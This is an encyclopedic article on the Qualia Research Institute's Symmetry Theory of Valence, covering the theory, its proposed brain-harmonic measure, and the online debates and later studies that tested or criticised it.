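# Reception and criticism of the Qualia Research Institute among effective altruists and rationalists

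## What does the Qualia Research Institute claim about pleasure and suffering?

The Qualia Research Institute (QRI) is a small Californian non-profit that studies conscious experience outside universities. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the painfulness of pain or the look of red. In a January 2021 strategy post, QRI said it aimed to develop a precise mathematical language for consciousness, understand what makes experiences pleasant or painful, and build technology that improves people's lives.

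Two blogs came before the institute. Andrés Gómez Emilsson, who has a master's degree in computational psychology from Stanford, began writing about consciousness on Qualia Computing in 2015, and Michael Edward Johnson wrote on Opentheory. Romeo Stevens joined them in 2017, and the three incorporated QRI in December 2018. It is still active. Qualia Computing's *QRI Copenhagen Meetup on October 23rd* (2026) invited anyone interested in consciousness to an evening meetup.

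QRI's best-known idea, the Symmetry Theory of Valence (STV), is older than QRI. Johnson introduced it in November 2016 in a short book, *Principia Qualia*. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience feels. According to STV, an experience's valence is the symmetry of the mathematical object that fully represents the experience.

Johnson presented this theory to effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities that hold many of their debates online. Effective altruists try to use evidence and argument to work out how a given amount of money or effort can do the most good, and they discuss their ideas on the EA Forum. Rationalists, whose main site is LessWrong, want to reason better, and many of them worry about advanced AI.

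Reducing suffering as far as possible requires comparing very different kinds of it, such as chronic pain, depression and the suffering of a caged hen. Health economists use the quality-adjusted life year, which discounts years lived with illness, but it relies on surveys that hens cannot answer. QRI hopes for a "valence meter", an instrument that would measure pleasantness directly from the nervous system. When Johnson announced his book on the EA Forum, he complained that effective altruists had focused heavily on suffering but nobody seemed to have a clear definition of it.

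### From an experience to a mathematical object

When psychologists simplify the vocabulary of emotion, they tend to find two main dimensions, valence and arousal (how energetic a person feels). In *The Symmetry Theory of Valence 2020 Overview*, Gómez Emilsson (2020) describes excitement as high on both, depression as low on both, serenity as high in valence and low in arousal, and anxiety as low in valence and high in arousal. An experience can also be mixed. Someone at a concert may love the music, need the toilet and have just gone through a break-up. Gómez Emilsson thinks there is still an overall answer to whether that person is having a good time, and STV is a theory of what determines that answer.

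The theory depends on an assumption that Johnson named qualia formalism, which holds that every experience has an exact mathematical representation. An extract from *Principia Qualia* published in 2017 describes this representation as a mathematical object "isomorphic" to the experience, meaning that the two match part for part. Chess notation is roughly comparable, in that a written record of a position shows where every piece stands and a player can rebuild the board from it. Johnson assumed that something similar exists, in principle, for what it is like to smell coffee. He also assumed that the mathematical object has a rich structure, and that valence is a definite quantity that one could in principle measure.

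Gómez Emilsson defends the outlook by comparing consciousness to electromagnetism. Lightning and magnets seemed only loosely related until physicists found four equations that covered both. But biologists who looked for a vital essence in living things found only increasingly complicated chemistry. QRI assumes that consciousness will turn out like electromagnetism, and Gómez Emilsson says it does so because it finds the assumption fruitful.

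The Qualia Research Institute modeled all this on Integrated Information Theory (IIT), the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's theory that consciousness is integrated causal structure, as it acknowledges on its wiki. IIT's proponents begin with features that they believe every experience has. According to *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), an experience exists for the one who has it, and it is specific, unitary, definite and structured. The proponents then turn each feature into a requirement on the causes and effects within a physical system. According to *Integrated information theory* (2026), an overview of the theory, the last step is to calculate a "cause-effect structure" and two quantities of integrated information, one for the system and one, Φ, for the structure.

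IIT's proponents intend the cause-effect structure as a full account of what an experience is like. Johnson adopted that goal but left the formulas open. He thought IIT might be wrong in its details, but that the right theory would one day let us derive the mathematical object representing a physical system's experience. Some property of that object would then have to correspond to pleasantness, and Johnson proposed that this property is symmetry. He wrote that there was too little information for a formal deduction, and offered symmetry as the property his various clues pointed to.

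### What "symmetry" means

In mathematics, a symmetry is a change that leaves an object looking the same. A square looks the same after a turn of 90, 180, 270 or 360 degrees about its centre, so it has four rotational symmetries. A non-square rectangle has only two, while a circle has infinitely many because it looks the same after a turn through any angle. By this standard, the circle is more symmetrical than the square, and the square is more symmetrical than the rectangle.

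An object's "symmetry group" is the set of all changes that leave it the same. A square's group has eight members, four rotations and four reflections. Qualia Research Institute's *PrincipiaQualia*, a wiki article on the book, quotes a later paper in which Johnson chose the size of this group as the standard measure for STV. He added that calculating it exactly might be impossible for the foreseeable future. One point out of place can destroy a symmetry, and the object representing a human mind would probably have very many dimensions. He suggested compressibility as one substitute. A repetitive pattern has a short description, so the shorter an object's description, the more symmetry it is likely to have.

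Johnson linked pleasant experiences to symmetry, neutral ones to asymmetry and unpleasant ones to "antisymmetry". His examples in sound are a major chord, white noise and nails on a chalkboard, respectively. Gómez Emilsson pictures some of the worst experiences as very regular patterns with flaws running through them. On this view, great suffering is structurally closer to bliss than either is to indifference.

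The square and the circle are only illustrations. In QRI's theory, the symmetry that matters is in the representation of the whole experience, not in the object perceived, though QRI also draws on the fact that many people enjoy looking at symmetrical things. Rich food is not symmetrical, but Gómez Emilsson says evolution has wired the nervous system so that eating it makes the *experience* more symmetrical. He explains boredom as a mechanism that adds dissonance once there is nothing left to learn, which is why a beautiful cathedral does not please a visitor for ever. In his account, the brain's "pleasure centres", small regions whose activation tends to feel good, are tuning knobs that help synchronise activity across the whole brain.

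QRI intends all this as a law of nature. *Symmetry Theory of Valence*, another article on its wiki, presents STV as a precise theory that holds for every conscious system, human or not.

### From the object to the brain

Nobody can yet write down the mathematical object for any experience, human or otherwise, and Johnson conceded in his book that the necessary theory and data were a long way off. To move toward an experiment, QRI needed something a laboratory could measure in a brain, and it found a starting point in the work of the neuroscientist Selen Atasoy.

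Atasoy, Donnelly and Pearson (2016), in *Human brain networks function in connectome-specific harmonic waves*, introduced a way of describing brain activity as a sum of the natural resonances of the brain's wiring. The wiring diagram is the "connectome", and the usual abbreviation for the method is CSHW, for connectome-specific harmonic waves. A guitar string helps to explain it. A plucked string can vibrate along its whole length, in halves, in thirds and so on, and any sound the string makes is some mixture of these simple vibrations. A network of nerve fibres also has a set of simple patterns, which researchers can calculate from the wiring alone. Once they have the patterns, they can rewrite a snapshot of brain activity as a mixture of them:

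activity = *a*₁ × pattern 1 + *a*₂ × pattern 2 + *a*₃ × pattern 3 + …

Each number *a* gives the strength of one pattern at that moment. The coarsest patterns divide the brain into a few large regions and the finest into many small patches. *Distributed harmonic patterns of structure-function dependence orchestrate human consciousness* (2023) explains that the "frequency" of such a pattern is how fine it is in space. The frequency of a musical note, by contrast, is a rate of vibration in time.

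Atasoy's method describes brain activity but includes no theory of pleasure. Gómez Emilsson linked the two in a talk on 7 June 2017, which he summarised in Qualia Computing's *Quantifying Bliss* (2017). He proposed treating the brain's harmonics much as a music theorist treats the notes of a chord. QRI's resulting score, the Consonance Dissonance Noise Signature (CDNS), is meant to measure how well the resonances fit together. The analyst lists the harmonics present in a brain and the power of each, then compares them two at a time (45 pairs for ten harmonics) and judges how consonant or dissonant each pair is. Adding up the results gives totals for consonance, dissonance and noise. According to the Qualia Research Institute's *Quantifying Bliss*, these three components together approximate valence.

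Playing two neighbouring piano keys together produces dissonance in this sense. Middle C vibrates about 262 times a second and the black key just above it about 277 times. The two waves drift in and out of step, so the sound swells and fades about 16 times a second. Their overtones clash in the same way. Gómez Emilsson takes from the nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz the idea that this rapid beating makes the combination sound rough and unpleasant. When two Cs an octave apart are played, the upper note vibrates exactly twice as fast as the lower, so the overtones line up and the beating disappears.

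Consonance is connected to symmetry because the wave an octave makes repeats at short, regular intervals. Shifting the wave by one interval leaves it unchanged, just as a quarter turn leaves a square unchanged. The beating of neighbouring keys disrupts that regularity. QRI therefore uses consonance among brain harmonics as a measurable proxy for the symmetry in STV.

### The theory and its stand-in

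STV and CDNS are separate claims, and much of the later dispute depends on the difference. QRI's wiki uses *D* for a recording of someone's brain and *S* for the mathematical object that corresponds to that person's experience. A complete science of consciousness would need a rule for deriving *S* from *D*, and then a way to read properties such as valence from *S*. STV addresses the second step, claiming that valence is the symmetry of *S*. CDNS estimates valence directly from *D*, without constructing *S*.

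To get from STV to CDNS, Johnson made two assumptions that he considered fairly modest. He assumed that the symmetry behind pleasure would show up at nearly every place and scale, so that an imperfect measurement of one part of the brain could still detect it. He also assumed that symmetry in the brain's networks and their activity would roughly imply symmetry in the mathematical object, and vice versa. Neither assumption is part of STV, so if they are false, CDNS could fail even though STV is true. CDNS could also predict how people say they feel even if STV is false, because consonance might merely tend to accompany pleasure.

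Gómez Emilsson made a similar distinction in 2020. He said the mathematical object is not directly observable, so QRI has to work from its "projections" in brain activity, heart rate, breathing and people's reports. Finding consonant brain harmonics in very pleasant states would validate STV, he said, but failing to find them would not refute it, because the symmetry might appear in some other way.

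### The debate in dates

- November 2016: Johnson published *Principia Qualia*. By late December he had announced it on the EA Forum and invited readers to examine it.
- November 2019: Shlegeris, in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, took questions on the EA Forum. He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. In the thread he called QRI's work "crankish", and Johnson replied at length.
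- 25 January 2021: QRI published its history and strategy for the year on the EA Forum, with an appeal for $1.5 million. On the same day Johnson (2021), in *Introducing Andrew Zuckerman, QRI's New Executive Director*, introduced Zuckerman, who had taken up the post in December 2020, and welcomed the chance to return to research.
- Later in 2021: Johnson posted a primer on STV to the EA Forum. Abby Hoskin answered that she knew of no empirical research to support the theory, and a long argument followed.
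- June 2023: Johnson, who had left QRI at some point after the primer, restated the theory in a paper, *Qualia Formalism and a Symmetry Theory of Valence*. It is mainly a shorter version of the book. In the summary given by Closer to Truth's *QRI's State Space, Qualia Formalism, Valence Realism*, the symmetry now belongs to "an information geometry of mind".
- June 2023 or after: Jessica Taylor published *A review of Principia Qualia* on LessWrong. She found Johnson's list of the problems that a theory of consciousness must solve broadly right, and his answer about symmetry badly wrong. In his reply Johnson recommended the new paper as clearer about his reasons for choosing symmetry.

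## Is there evidence for the theory, and could evidence refute it?

In 2021 Johnson posted *A Primer on the Symmetry Theory of Valence* to the EA Forum. He wrote that CDNS, the score of how well the brain's resonances fit together, had given QRI "a full empirical theory of suffering". He claimed that suffering and dissonance in the brain always occur together. He also said that QRI had spent 2020 building software to run the whole analysis itself, from brain scan to harmonics, but he reported no results.

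### The request for data

Abby Hoskin, then a doctoral student in neuroscience and psychology at Princeton, asked for any evidence that dissonance, as CDNS measures it, goes with suffering. Her own research used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through the oxygen that brain tissue consumes. She suggested that researchers scan people while they do things that make them suffer or feel peaceful, and see whether CDNS changes. She said she would reconsider if QRI had such evidence, but found it bizarre that Johnson had not led with it.

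In a blunter reply to another reader, she wrote that QRI's claims sounded "nonsensical and presented with baffling confidence" to an expert. She said scientists had observed brain oscillations for about a century and had linked them to sleep stages and memory formation, but she knew of nobody who had linked asynchrony to suffering.

Johnson answered that QRI was short of money, that brain data are noisy, and that QRI had no peer-reviewed work on the question yet. It was analysing recordings of people who had taken MDMA and of people in jhana, a series of states of deep absorption in Buddhist meditation, the first of which are joyful. He said the early results seemed "fairly promising" and that he hoped to have something under review in six months. In the meantime, he pointed out that music feels good and nails on a chalkboard feel bad, though he called this only circumstantial evidence.

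The evidence from music is weak, even as circumstantial evidence. In *Music and awe*, 50 listeners gave consonant music an average pleasure rating of 6.40 and dissonant music 5.74, but they found the dissonant music more powerful and more awe-inspiring. Their pleasure hardly changed as dissonance increased, until it dropped sharply at the highest level. STV is also about the listener's experience, not the sound, so these results support it only if consonance in the music produces consonance in the brain, which is part of what QRI needed to show.

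Hoskin also asked why none of QRI's collaborators had run her experiment. Princeton did not charge its researchers for scans, and QRI's team page listed people from Princeton. Johnson said he would pass the idea on, but added that he too had thought such experiments were simple until he learned how messy brain imaging is. Hoskin found this exasperating. She had asked only for some data consistent with the theory, not for a perfect study.

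Johnson gave his fullest answer later in the thread. He said that Atasoy had not released her code, so QRI had to rebuild her method. QRI had written the CDNS algorithm, but still needed to validate it on audio samples before applying it to brains with much confidence. He wished he had analysed data to send his questioner, and agreed that she was right to ask. Four years after Gómez Emilsson proposed the score, QRI had not finished checking it on sound, where musicians and acousticians already know roughly what the answers should be. Although Johnson had described it as a full empirical theory, QRI's theory still had only a plan for measurement.

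The plan's focus on extreme pleasure was also a weakness. Johnson preferred these recordings partly because his team found them nicer to work with and partly because he expected pleasant states to be more stable, which suits a slow scanner. But people in jhana are also very still and focused, so if their brains turned out to be unusually consonant, concentration might be the reason. Hoskin's design included suffering, which a study needs to include if it is testing the claim that dissonance *is* suffering.

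### EEG or fMRI?

Hoskin also asked why QRI did not use electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. EEG is far cheaper than fMRI and tracks changes within thousandths of a second. It seemed to her the obvious tool if the theory was about neurons oscillating in or out of step.

Johnson replied that CDNS requires a list of the harmonics active in the brain, and each harmonic is a pattern spread across the brain's whole network. Recovering those patterns from the scalp requires working out where each signal came from, and he said nobody could yet do this accurately enough. He said there might be another way to test STV with EEG, and hoped QRI would find one. Hoskin appreciated the concrete answer and said she did not know enough about calculating harmonics from EEG to judge how feasible it was.

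He also separated dissonance from asynchrony. Two brain regions are asynchronous if their rhythms are unrelated, but QRI uses "dissonance" only for rhythms that clash, as neighbouring piano keys do when played together. This distinction weakens one of Hoskin's arguments, because even if nobody has linked asynchrony with suffering, that is little evidence about dissonance in QRI's sense. The distinction doesn't support STV either, since nobody had linked that kind of dissonance with suffering.

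Johnson had a good reason for preferring fMRI, but it has the opposite weakness, since it is much too slow to follow the brain's fast electrical rhythms. The harmonics it reveals are patterns in space, so QRI has to assume that rules about musical notes, which clash in time, also apply to them. Researchers cannot test that assumption with a scanner alone.

QRI was also less wary of EEG when the results were encouraging. In the 2019 thread with Shlegeris, Johnson said that the best existing fMRI method explained about 16% of the variation in people's reports of how good or bad they felt. He expected QRI to do far better, based on informal in-house estimates of EEG coherence during "peak states". In 2021 he told Hoskin that QRI had looked at various measures of EEG coherence and found them all inadequate. Rough data can reasonably suggest an idea, but it can't justify being as confident as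 Johnson was in 2019.

By the end of the exchange, Hoskin described Johnson's answers as "much more satisfying and comprehensible" than his earlier ones. She agreed that activity in certain brain areas might make pleasure or suffering more likely, and that researchers could test this. She still thought treating the brain like a musical instrument was a mistake, and wanted to know why dissonance between two regions would hurt. Johnson said that it might simply be a basic fact about the world, as the speed of light seems to be. He had told another critic that the step from symmetry to pleasure was "a huge, huge, huge jump" and an educated guess, which Hoskin found "incredibly unsatisfying".

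Much of the thread was about tone. Hoskin had said that nobody at QRI seemed to have a doctorate in neuroscience, and complained of its "incomprehensible" jargon. Michael Plant of the Happier Lives Institute, which studies how to improve well-being, listed about a dozen terms in the primer that he could not follow, and Johnson defined most of them for him. Johnson had also told Hoskin, with a smiley, that he expected certain realities of neuroscience to surprise her as she finished her PhD. Gregory Lewis called this smug and said most people would consider her the expert of the two. An anonymous commenter thought Lewis "unnecessarily mean", while Linch, a regular on the forum, agreed with Lewis's points but not his tone. Johnson apologised to Hoskin for anything disrespectful and conceded that he had written the primer for readers who already knew QRI's work, but Lewis did not retract anything.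 Hoskin, who had softened her own first comment, said Johnson's answers had improved after people criticised him.

### Gómez Emilsson's defence

In a long comment in the discussion, Gómez Emilsson gave reasons for believing STV. His main evidence was *The Human Default Consciousness and Its Disruption*, an EEG study of jhana meditation. He said it showed a very close match between the jhanas and smoothly repeating EEG patterns, including activity that resembled a seizure but had a harmonic structure. Meditators describe these states as blissful, simple and smooth, which seemed to him to agree with their brain recordings.

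He sent nearly the same text to the blogger Scott Alexander and published it in Qualia Computing's *On Dark Rooms, Jhanas, Ecstasy, and the Symmetry Theory of Valence*. There he added that the seizure-like activity "does not seem to have a direct conscious correlate". That removes the most striking part of the evidence. STV is a theory about conscious experience, so a pattern that the meditator does not feel cannot explain the meditator's bliss. One commenter on the forum noted that seizures can be blissful or terrifying, and thought it well established that this depends on where in the brain they occur. The smooth patterns still fit STV, but they would also fit the idea that a calm, concentrated mind produces regular brain activity, whether or not regularity is what feels good.

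Gómez Emilsson's prediction in the same comment is more useful. He predicted a double dissociation between the brain's pleasure centres and large-scale harmony, meaning that researchers could produce each without the other, which would show that the two are distinct. According to QRI, if researchers suppressed the pleasure centres and imposed harmonious activity on the brain from outside, the person should feel good. If they activated the pleasure centres but blocked the harmony that would normally follow, the person should not feel good. He expected similar results for prediction errors, which some neuroscientists believe the brain is always trying to reduce. A person whose brain made many such errors could still feel wonderful, provided the brain was harmonious.

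Many theories could account for a regular EEG during meditation, but few would predict that stimulating a pleasure centre can stop being pleasant while the centre keeps working. This is the best test anyone in the thread proposed, but it would be hard to carry out. An experimenter would need an agreed measure of harmony, and would have to control harmony across the whole brain and the pleasure centres, which lie deep in the brain, independently of each other in an awake person. Gómez Emilsson did not describe a procedure.

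He also wrote that, as far as he knew, "nobody outside of QRI really 'gets it'", with Alexander as a possible exception. (In the blog version this became "very few people".) Understanding it, he said, requires giving the theory the benefit of the doubt, sharing enough background assumptions and having a wide enough range of experiences. He had needed about three years of thought, along with much meditation and many "exotic high-energy experiences". One reader replied that he seemed to be asking people to become more suggestible and feel that the theory was true before they could understand it. Johnson defended him by saying that several of QRI's advisers had begun as sceptics and later been persuaded. The reader's argument was stronger, because a feeling that the theory fits is poor evidence after three years of looking for that fit, and critics who lack the experiences cannot check it. Unusual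 experiences may well still suggest hypotheses that would not occur to other people.

### Could a failed test count against it?

In the 2019 thread, Johnson described STV as perhaps the only theory of valence laid out well enough to be falsifiable. In 2021 he added that there are generally clear ways to disprove claims of identity. He was right in principle, because if pleasantness *is* the symmetry of a certain mathematical object, one pleasant experience with an asymmetrical object would refute the theory. But nobody can compute that object, so there is no way to look for such a counterexample.

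A laboratory can test only CDNS or some similar measure. Johnson told Hoskin that the claim about the mathematical object was "core STV", while the link between dissonance and suffering belonged to a "looser second layer", which he did not expect to be exactly true. Yet the primer had stated this second claim without exceptions. If a scan found harmony in a miserable person's brain, QRI could give up the measure and keep the theory, as Gómez Emilsson had already allowed in 2020.

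Other theories face this problem too. When nineteenth-century astronomers found that Uranus was off its predicted course, they kept Newton's law of gravity, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune. When Mercury also went off course, they looked for another planet, but there was none, and the error was in Newton's law. A failed prediction shows that something is wrong but not what, so the useful question is how much a failure should lower confidence in the theory.

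Johnson's own figures from 2019 allow a rough calculation. He gave at least an 80% chance that every experience has an exact mathematical representation, a 95% chance that STV is true if so, and a 70% chance that CDNS is a good stand-in for symmetry in human brains. That puts STV at 0.80 × 0.95, or 76%. Purely as an illustration, assume that a test succeeds only if STV is true and the measure is good, and that the one has no bearing on the other. In 1,000 imaginary cases:

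- STV is true and the measure is good in 532, and the test succeeds.
- STV is true but the measure is bad in 228, and the test fails.
- STV is false in 240, and the test fails.

STV is true in 228 of the 468 cases where the test fails, or 49%. One clean failure should therefore have moved Johnson's odds in favour of STV from about three to one to roughly even, a large change for a supposedly unfalsifiable theory. If QRI then devised a second measure that was equally trustworthy and had unrelated flaws, a failure on it would lower the probability of STV to 22%. A failure on a third such measure would lower it to 8%.

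The real effect would probably be smaller, because all three measures would rely on Johnson's assumption that symmetry in the brain mirrors symmetry in the object. They could therefore fail together while STV was true. With only 30% confidence in CDNS, a failure would leave STV at 69%, so anyone who lowers their confidence in CDNS after seeing the result can protect the theory almost completely. QRI could prevent this if, before collecting the data, it published the measure, the experiment and the result that would count as failure.

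A successful test would be ambiguous too. In the 2021 thread, Johnson raised the possibility that STV is "false but generative". The brain might seek harmony to regulate itself, and harmony might accompany pleasure without being pleasure. Suppose there is a 30% chance that CDNS would track pleasure even if STV were false. On Johnson's figures, a success would then raise the probability of STV only from 76% to 88%, and a failure would lower it to 58%.

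Evidence could make STV very hard to believe, though no single experiment could refute it. Hoskin complained that the theory made no sense and had no data behind it, and Shlegeris used the word "crankish" in 2019. The critics in the thread did not call STV unfalsifiable or pseudoscientific, and no other critic seems to have done so in print.

### The quarrel over Integrated Information Theory

Some scientists have called Integrated Information Theory (IIT), which Johnson took as his model, pseudoscience. In September 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter objecting to news coverage that presented IIT as a leading and well-tested theory. They argued that the reported experiments had tested only some side predictions, and that IIT should be labeled pseudoscience until someone could test the theory as a whole. In *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025, a large group of critics argued that IIT's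 core claims are untestable even in principle. Tononi and his colleagues replied in the same journal that the accusation came from a clash between an approach that begins with experience and one that treats consciousness as a kind of computation.

The critics' argument applies at least as strongly to STV. IIT's supporters have published formulas, though the calculation is infeasible for a whole brain. In a large collaboration with supporters of a rival theory, they also agreed beforehand that IIT predicted sustained synchronisation at the back of the brain, and the researchers did not find it. STV has no formula of its own for the object and has not had a public test of this kind.

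Whether the word "pseudoscience" would be fair is a separate question. Hakwan Lau, who signed the 2023 letter, applied it to important claims that have no scientific support, are unlikely to gain any soon, and are presented as established. STV makes important claims, and it had no direct support in 2021. QRI's record on presenting the theory as established is mixed. The phrase "a full empirical theory of suffering" gives the wrong impression, but when Hoskin asked for the data, Johnson told her that there were none to show, and he called STV a guess, admissions that people passing off a theory as established do not usually make.

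### Tests since 2021

QRI had by then been promising a test for some time. In 2019 Johnson hoped to "validate or falsify STV within a year" if certain partnerships came through. In January 2021 QRI planned to explore STV on "high-valence data sets" that year. In the thread that followed the primer, Johnson first mentioned having a paper under review in six months, then circulating results privately within a few months. Gómez Emilsson said that QRI was testing the theory in several ways and would publish a large paper, and he hoped that EEG findings from meditators would follow in 2022. One sympathetic reader told them that tiny studies would be fine, but not "promising so far" without details.

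There is no known published test of STV or CDNS since then, by QRI or anyone else. Center for Sentience's *The 2026 Program* announced an outside project to turn the idea into mathematics that could apply to digital systems, but the project's paper is still in progress.

Other scientists have studied the state that interested QRI most. In *The neuroscience of highly stable, positive, and refined states of consciousness* (2025), Yang, Potash and colleagues used a very powerful fMRI machine to scan 20 people as they moved through the eight jhanas and, for comparison, as they did counting and memory tasks. They split the brain activity into natural patterns much like Atasoy's, but calculated them from the shape of the brain's surface instead of its wiring.

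The patterns were generally weaker during jhana than during those tasks. Their average power fell from the first jhana to the fifth and then partly recovered, and it was not associated with the meditators' ratings of equanimity. The team had expected a different result because its earlier study of one meditator had found stronger activity. These findings don't test STV, because Yang and colleagues measured how strong the patterns were, while CDNS concerns how well they fit together, and weaker patterns can fit together as well as stronger ones. But the team had much of what Johnson said he needed, including the meditators, the scans and a list of harmonics with their strengths, so someone could now attempt the pairwise comparison that QRI described in 2017.

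For *Multimodal neurophenomenology of advanced concentration absorption meditation*, Chowdhury, Bianciardi and colleagues recorded the brain activity of one meditator with more than 23,000 hours of experience. During jhana, the brain's networks became more connected overall and less divided into separate modules, while its electrical oscillations weakened. The signals also became more complex, in the sense of being harder to compress, and these measures correlated with the meditator's bliss. Johnson had suggested compressibility as a practical substitute for symmetry, so QRI's theory implies that blissful states should be easier to compress. The result is only slight evidence against the theory, because the study had one participant and measured brain signals instead of the mathematical object whose symmetry the theory describes.

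The other study, *Integrated Phenomenology and Brain Connectivity Demonstrate Changes in Nonlinear Processing*, followed one meditator through 29 EEG sessions. The researchers compared a measure of synchrony between brain rhythms with measures of other kinds of interaction, and compared both with the meditator's own ratings. They did not calculate consonance or include a condition in which the meditator suffered, so this is not Hoskin's experiment either. But it shows that researchers can study synchrony and experience together with the cheap equipment she recommended.

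## Could symmetry explain why experiences feel good or bad?

Even if scans found harmony in the brain wherever there was pleasure, the question of why harmony should feel good would remain. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain's algorithms and what they imply for AI safety, raised this question in 2021, when Johnson posted his primer on LessWrong. Byrnes said he had spent little time on QRI's work and might be misunderstanding it, but he examined the theory in more depth than most of its critics.

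### Super Mario's memory

Byrnes expected a theory of suffering to be about computation, because brains evolved to make calculations that helped our ancestors survive, and suffering is part of those calculations, since people make decisions to avoid it. He imagined two people running Super Mario on a computer and watching the ones and zeros in its memory. One proposes that Mario is doing well when the digits come in long runs, as in 11111000111100000000, and badly when they alternate quickly, as in 101010101101010. Byrnes said this was possible, but that it would be a coincidence and explain nothing.

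Johnson agreed about Mario but not about brains, saying that if the brain is a "harmonic computer", its large-scale structure might reveal how well it is doing by its own standards. Another reader instead compared pleasure to viscosity, which depends on a liquid's overall structure.

A programmer can store Mario's coins at any memory address without changing the game, but a neuron's connections largely determine what it does. A large-scale pattern might well mean something in a brain, then, which helps Johnson's case. The comparison with viscosity helps him less, because physicists can show how the motion and attraction of molecules make a liquid resist flowing, while QRI has no such account of how harmony makes an experience pleasant. Byrnes's analogy doesn't refute STV, but Johnson's answer to it depends on an unproven assumption.

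### From a sore finger to the whole brain and back

Byrnes also objected that waves and symmetries carry little information, yet people can tell whether they are suffering from a sore arm, a sore finger, breathlessness or guilt. Johnson replied that dissonance has a kind of direction. He compared it to a spider's web, which is symmetrical until a fly lands in it, when the spider can tell from the new vibrations where the fly is. Another reader answered more simply that describing what is wrong takes a lot of information, but how bad it feels could be a single number. Byrnes said he believed this too, and had raised the problem only for STV as he understood it. The objection fails because STV is a theory of how bad an experience is, and the rest of the mathematical object represents its content.

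A single number can also guide behaviour better than one might expect, as the EA Forum user Vaniver pointed out in 2019. Suppose discomfort is hunger squared plus thirst squared. A person with a hunger of 3 and a thirst of 1 has a discomfort of 10. Reducing hunger by one lowers discomfort to 5, while reducing thirst by one lowers it only to 9, so food is more urgent. Vaniver thought harmony could work the same way, with hunger showing up as missing consonance or added dissonance.

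Byrnes's next objection was harder to answer. Suffering changes what people say and do, so information about it must reach the circuits that control speech and movement. But a single neuron has almost no access to a pattern across the whole brain, just as one digit of Mario's memory reveals almost nothing about the rest. To detect the pattern, the neuron would need inputs from all over the brain and complicated timing circuits. If suffering were a particular chemical signal instead, the brain could send it wherever it was needed.

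Johnson said that STV is, strictly speaking, a metaphysical claim, not a claim about how brains work, but he didn't want to hide behind this. He suggested that small regions of the brain, larger regions and the whole brain might all seek symmetry at once, which would give "at least a hint" of how information could travel between them. The reader who had mentioned viscosity added that a single atom has no access to the structure of the whole liquid either, and that brain-wide electromagnetic fields might influence individual neurons.

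However, pain differs from the viscosity of a liquid in that people report their pain. Order in the parts also does not guarantee order in the whole, since each section of an orchestra can be in tune with itself but out of tune with the others. Johnson's hint may be worth pursuing, but he had not described a mechanism.

Byrnes also asked the reverse question of how torture could cause suffering, since he saw no systematic way for a local signal to change a brain-wide pattern. Johnson thought he had already answered this. The reverse question is easier for STV, because local events can spread through the brain, as when an epileptic seizure begins in one small spot. But STV also has to explain why injuries make the brain more dissonant and food makes it more consonant. Gómez Emilsson's answer is that evolution wired it that way, which may be true but leaves the wiring unexplained.

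### Symmetry of what?

Byrnes then asked what Johnson meant by "symmetry". He knew of no interesting symmetry in a brain, since swapping front and back would put the frontal lobe where the visual areas are. He couldn't think of one in an experience either, and mockingly suggested that a mind thinking only about cucumber sandwiches would stay the same if someone swapped the concepts of rain and snow.

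Johnson answered that STV is about the mathematical object that represents an experience, and that nobody yet knows what kind of object this is. He said the right measure of symmetry should be obvious once there is a full theory of consciousness, and will probably come from physics. Byrnes objected that in that case the primer should not have called STV a "crisp formalism". Johnson partly defended the phrase but conceded that STV was, more precisely, a "dependent formalism" that relied on something that did not yet exist.

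This is a serious gap, because an object's symmetry depends on which of its features count. There are 24 ways to rearrange the four corners of a square. Only eight keep neighbouring corners next to each other, and if one corner is red and has to stay where it is, only two remain. Gregory Lewis raised a related worry on the EA Forum in 2017. He first argued that matching experiences to different mathematical objects might not preserve symmetry, but another commenter pointed out that rotating a cube doesn't change its symmetry, and Lewis admitted the mistake. He still worried that very many objects could be matched to the same experiences. Johnson's requirement that the object match the experience part for part would rule most of them out, but only after someone has decided what the parts are and which relations between them matter.

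Byrnes also questioned compressibility, one of Johnson's practical substitutes for symmetry. Someone who can think of nothing but a painful toe has a simple experience, which should be easy to compress, but it is unpleasant. QRI could reply that the worst experiences are regular patterns with flaws in them, as Gómez Emilsson has suggested. The toy example below, in which each pattern is a ring of sixteen digits, shows the difficulty with that reply.

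| Pattern | Kind of experience it stands for | Rotations that leave it the same | Short description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0101010101010101 | Pleasant | 8 | "01" eight times |
| 0101010111010101 | Unpleasant | 1 | "01" eight times, with the ninth digit changed |
| 0110100010111001 | Neutral | 1 | None, so list all the digits |

Counting rotations gives the unpleasant pattern the same score as the neutral one, and measuring compressibility gives it a better score. Neither measure puts neutral experiences in the middle, so STV needs a separate measure for suffering. Johnson wrote in *Principia Qualia* that such a measure was possible, but he did not give one because he worried that the knowledge could be dangerous, so the book left out a large part of what a theory of suffering needs. CDNS does count dissonance separately, but it is only a stand-in for the theory.

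### A marker of something good

Vaniver was more sympathetic to QRI than Byrnes was, and found Atasoy's brain harmonics promising, but agreed with Shlegeris's criticisms of STV. It is easier to see why evolution would build a brain that keeps the body within safe limits than one that seeks symmetry, so Vaniver suspected that symmetry was a by-product and would turn out to be "a marker for something important and good", such as focus, rather than pleasure itself.

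Johnson called this a great description and said that QRI had considered the possibility. He had already named this fallback the Symmetry Theory of Homeostatic Regulation in 2017, and would later call it "false but generative".

The by-product view explains the meditation evidence as well as STV does and assumes less. The two views make different predictions about Byrnes's sore toe. A person absorbed in severe pain is very focused, so their brain should be fairly symmetrical if symmetry is a marker of focus, but not if symmetry *is* pleasure. Vaniver also suggested that there might be many harmonious brain states that clash with one another, perhaps corresponding to different moods, and wondered whether each would feel good. A harmonious state that felt bad would support the by-product view.

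### Jessica Taylor's review

Johnson begins *Principia Qualia* by arguing for "bottom-up" theories, which start from physics, because he sees no reason to expect a neat match between how experience feels and the physics underneath. Taylor replied in her review that without such a match, a theory that starts from physics will have trouble explaining feelings. She also pointed out that physics rests on observations, which are themselves conscious experiences, so a theory of consciousness should not treat physics as already complete. Johnson answered only the first point. He said that symmetry often appears at several scales, which might let a theory get from physics to experience. Symmetry does sometimes carry over to a larger scale, as in a grain of salt, where the atoms form a regular lattice and the grain is a cube, but a heap of these grains is not symmetrical.

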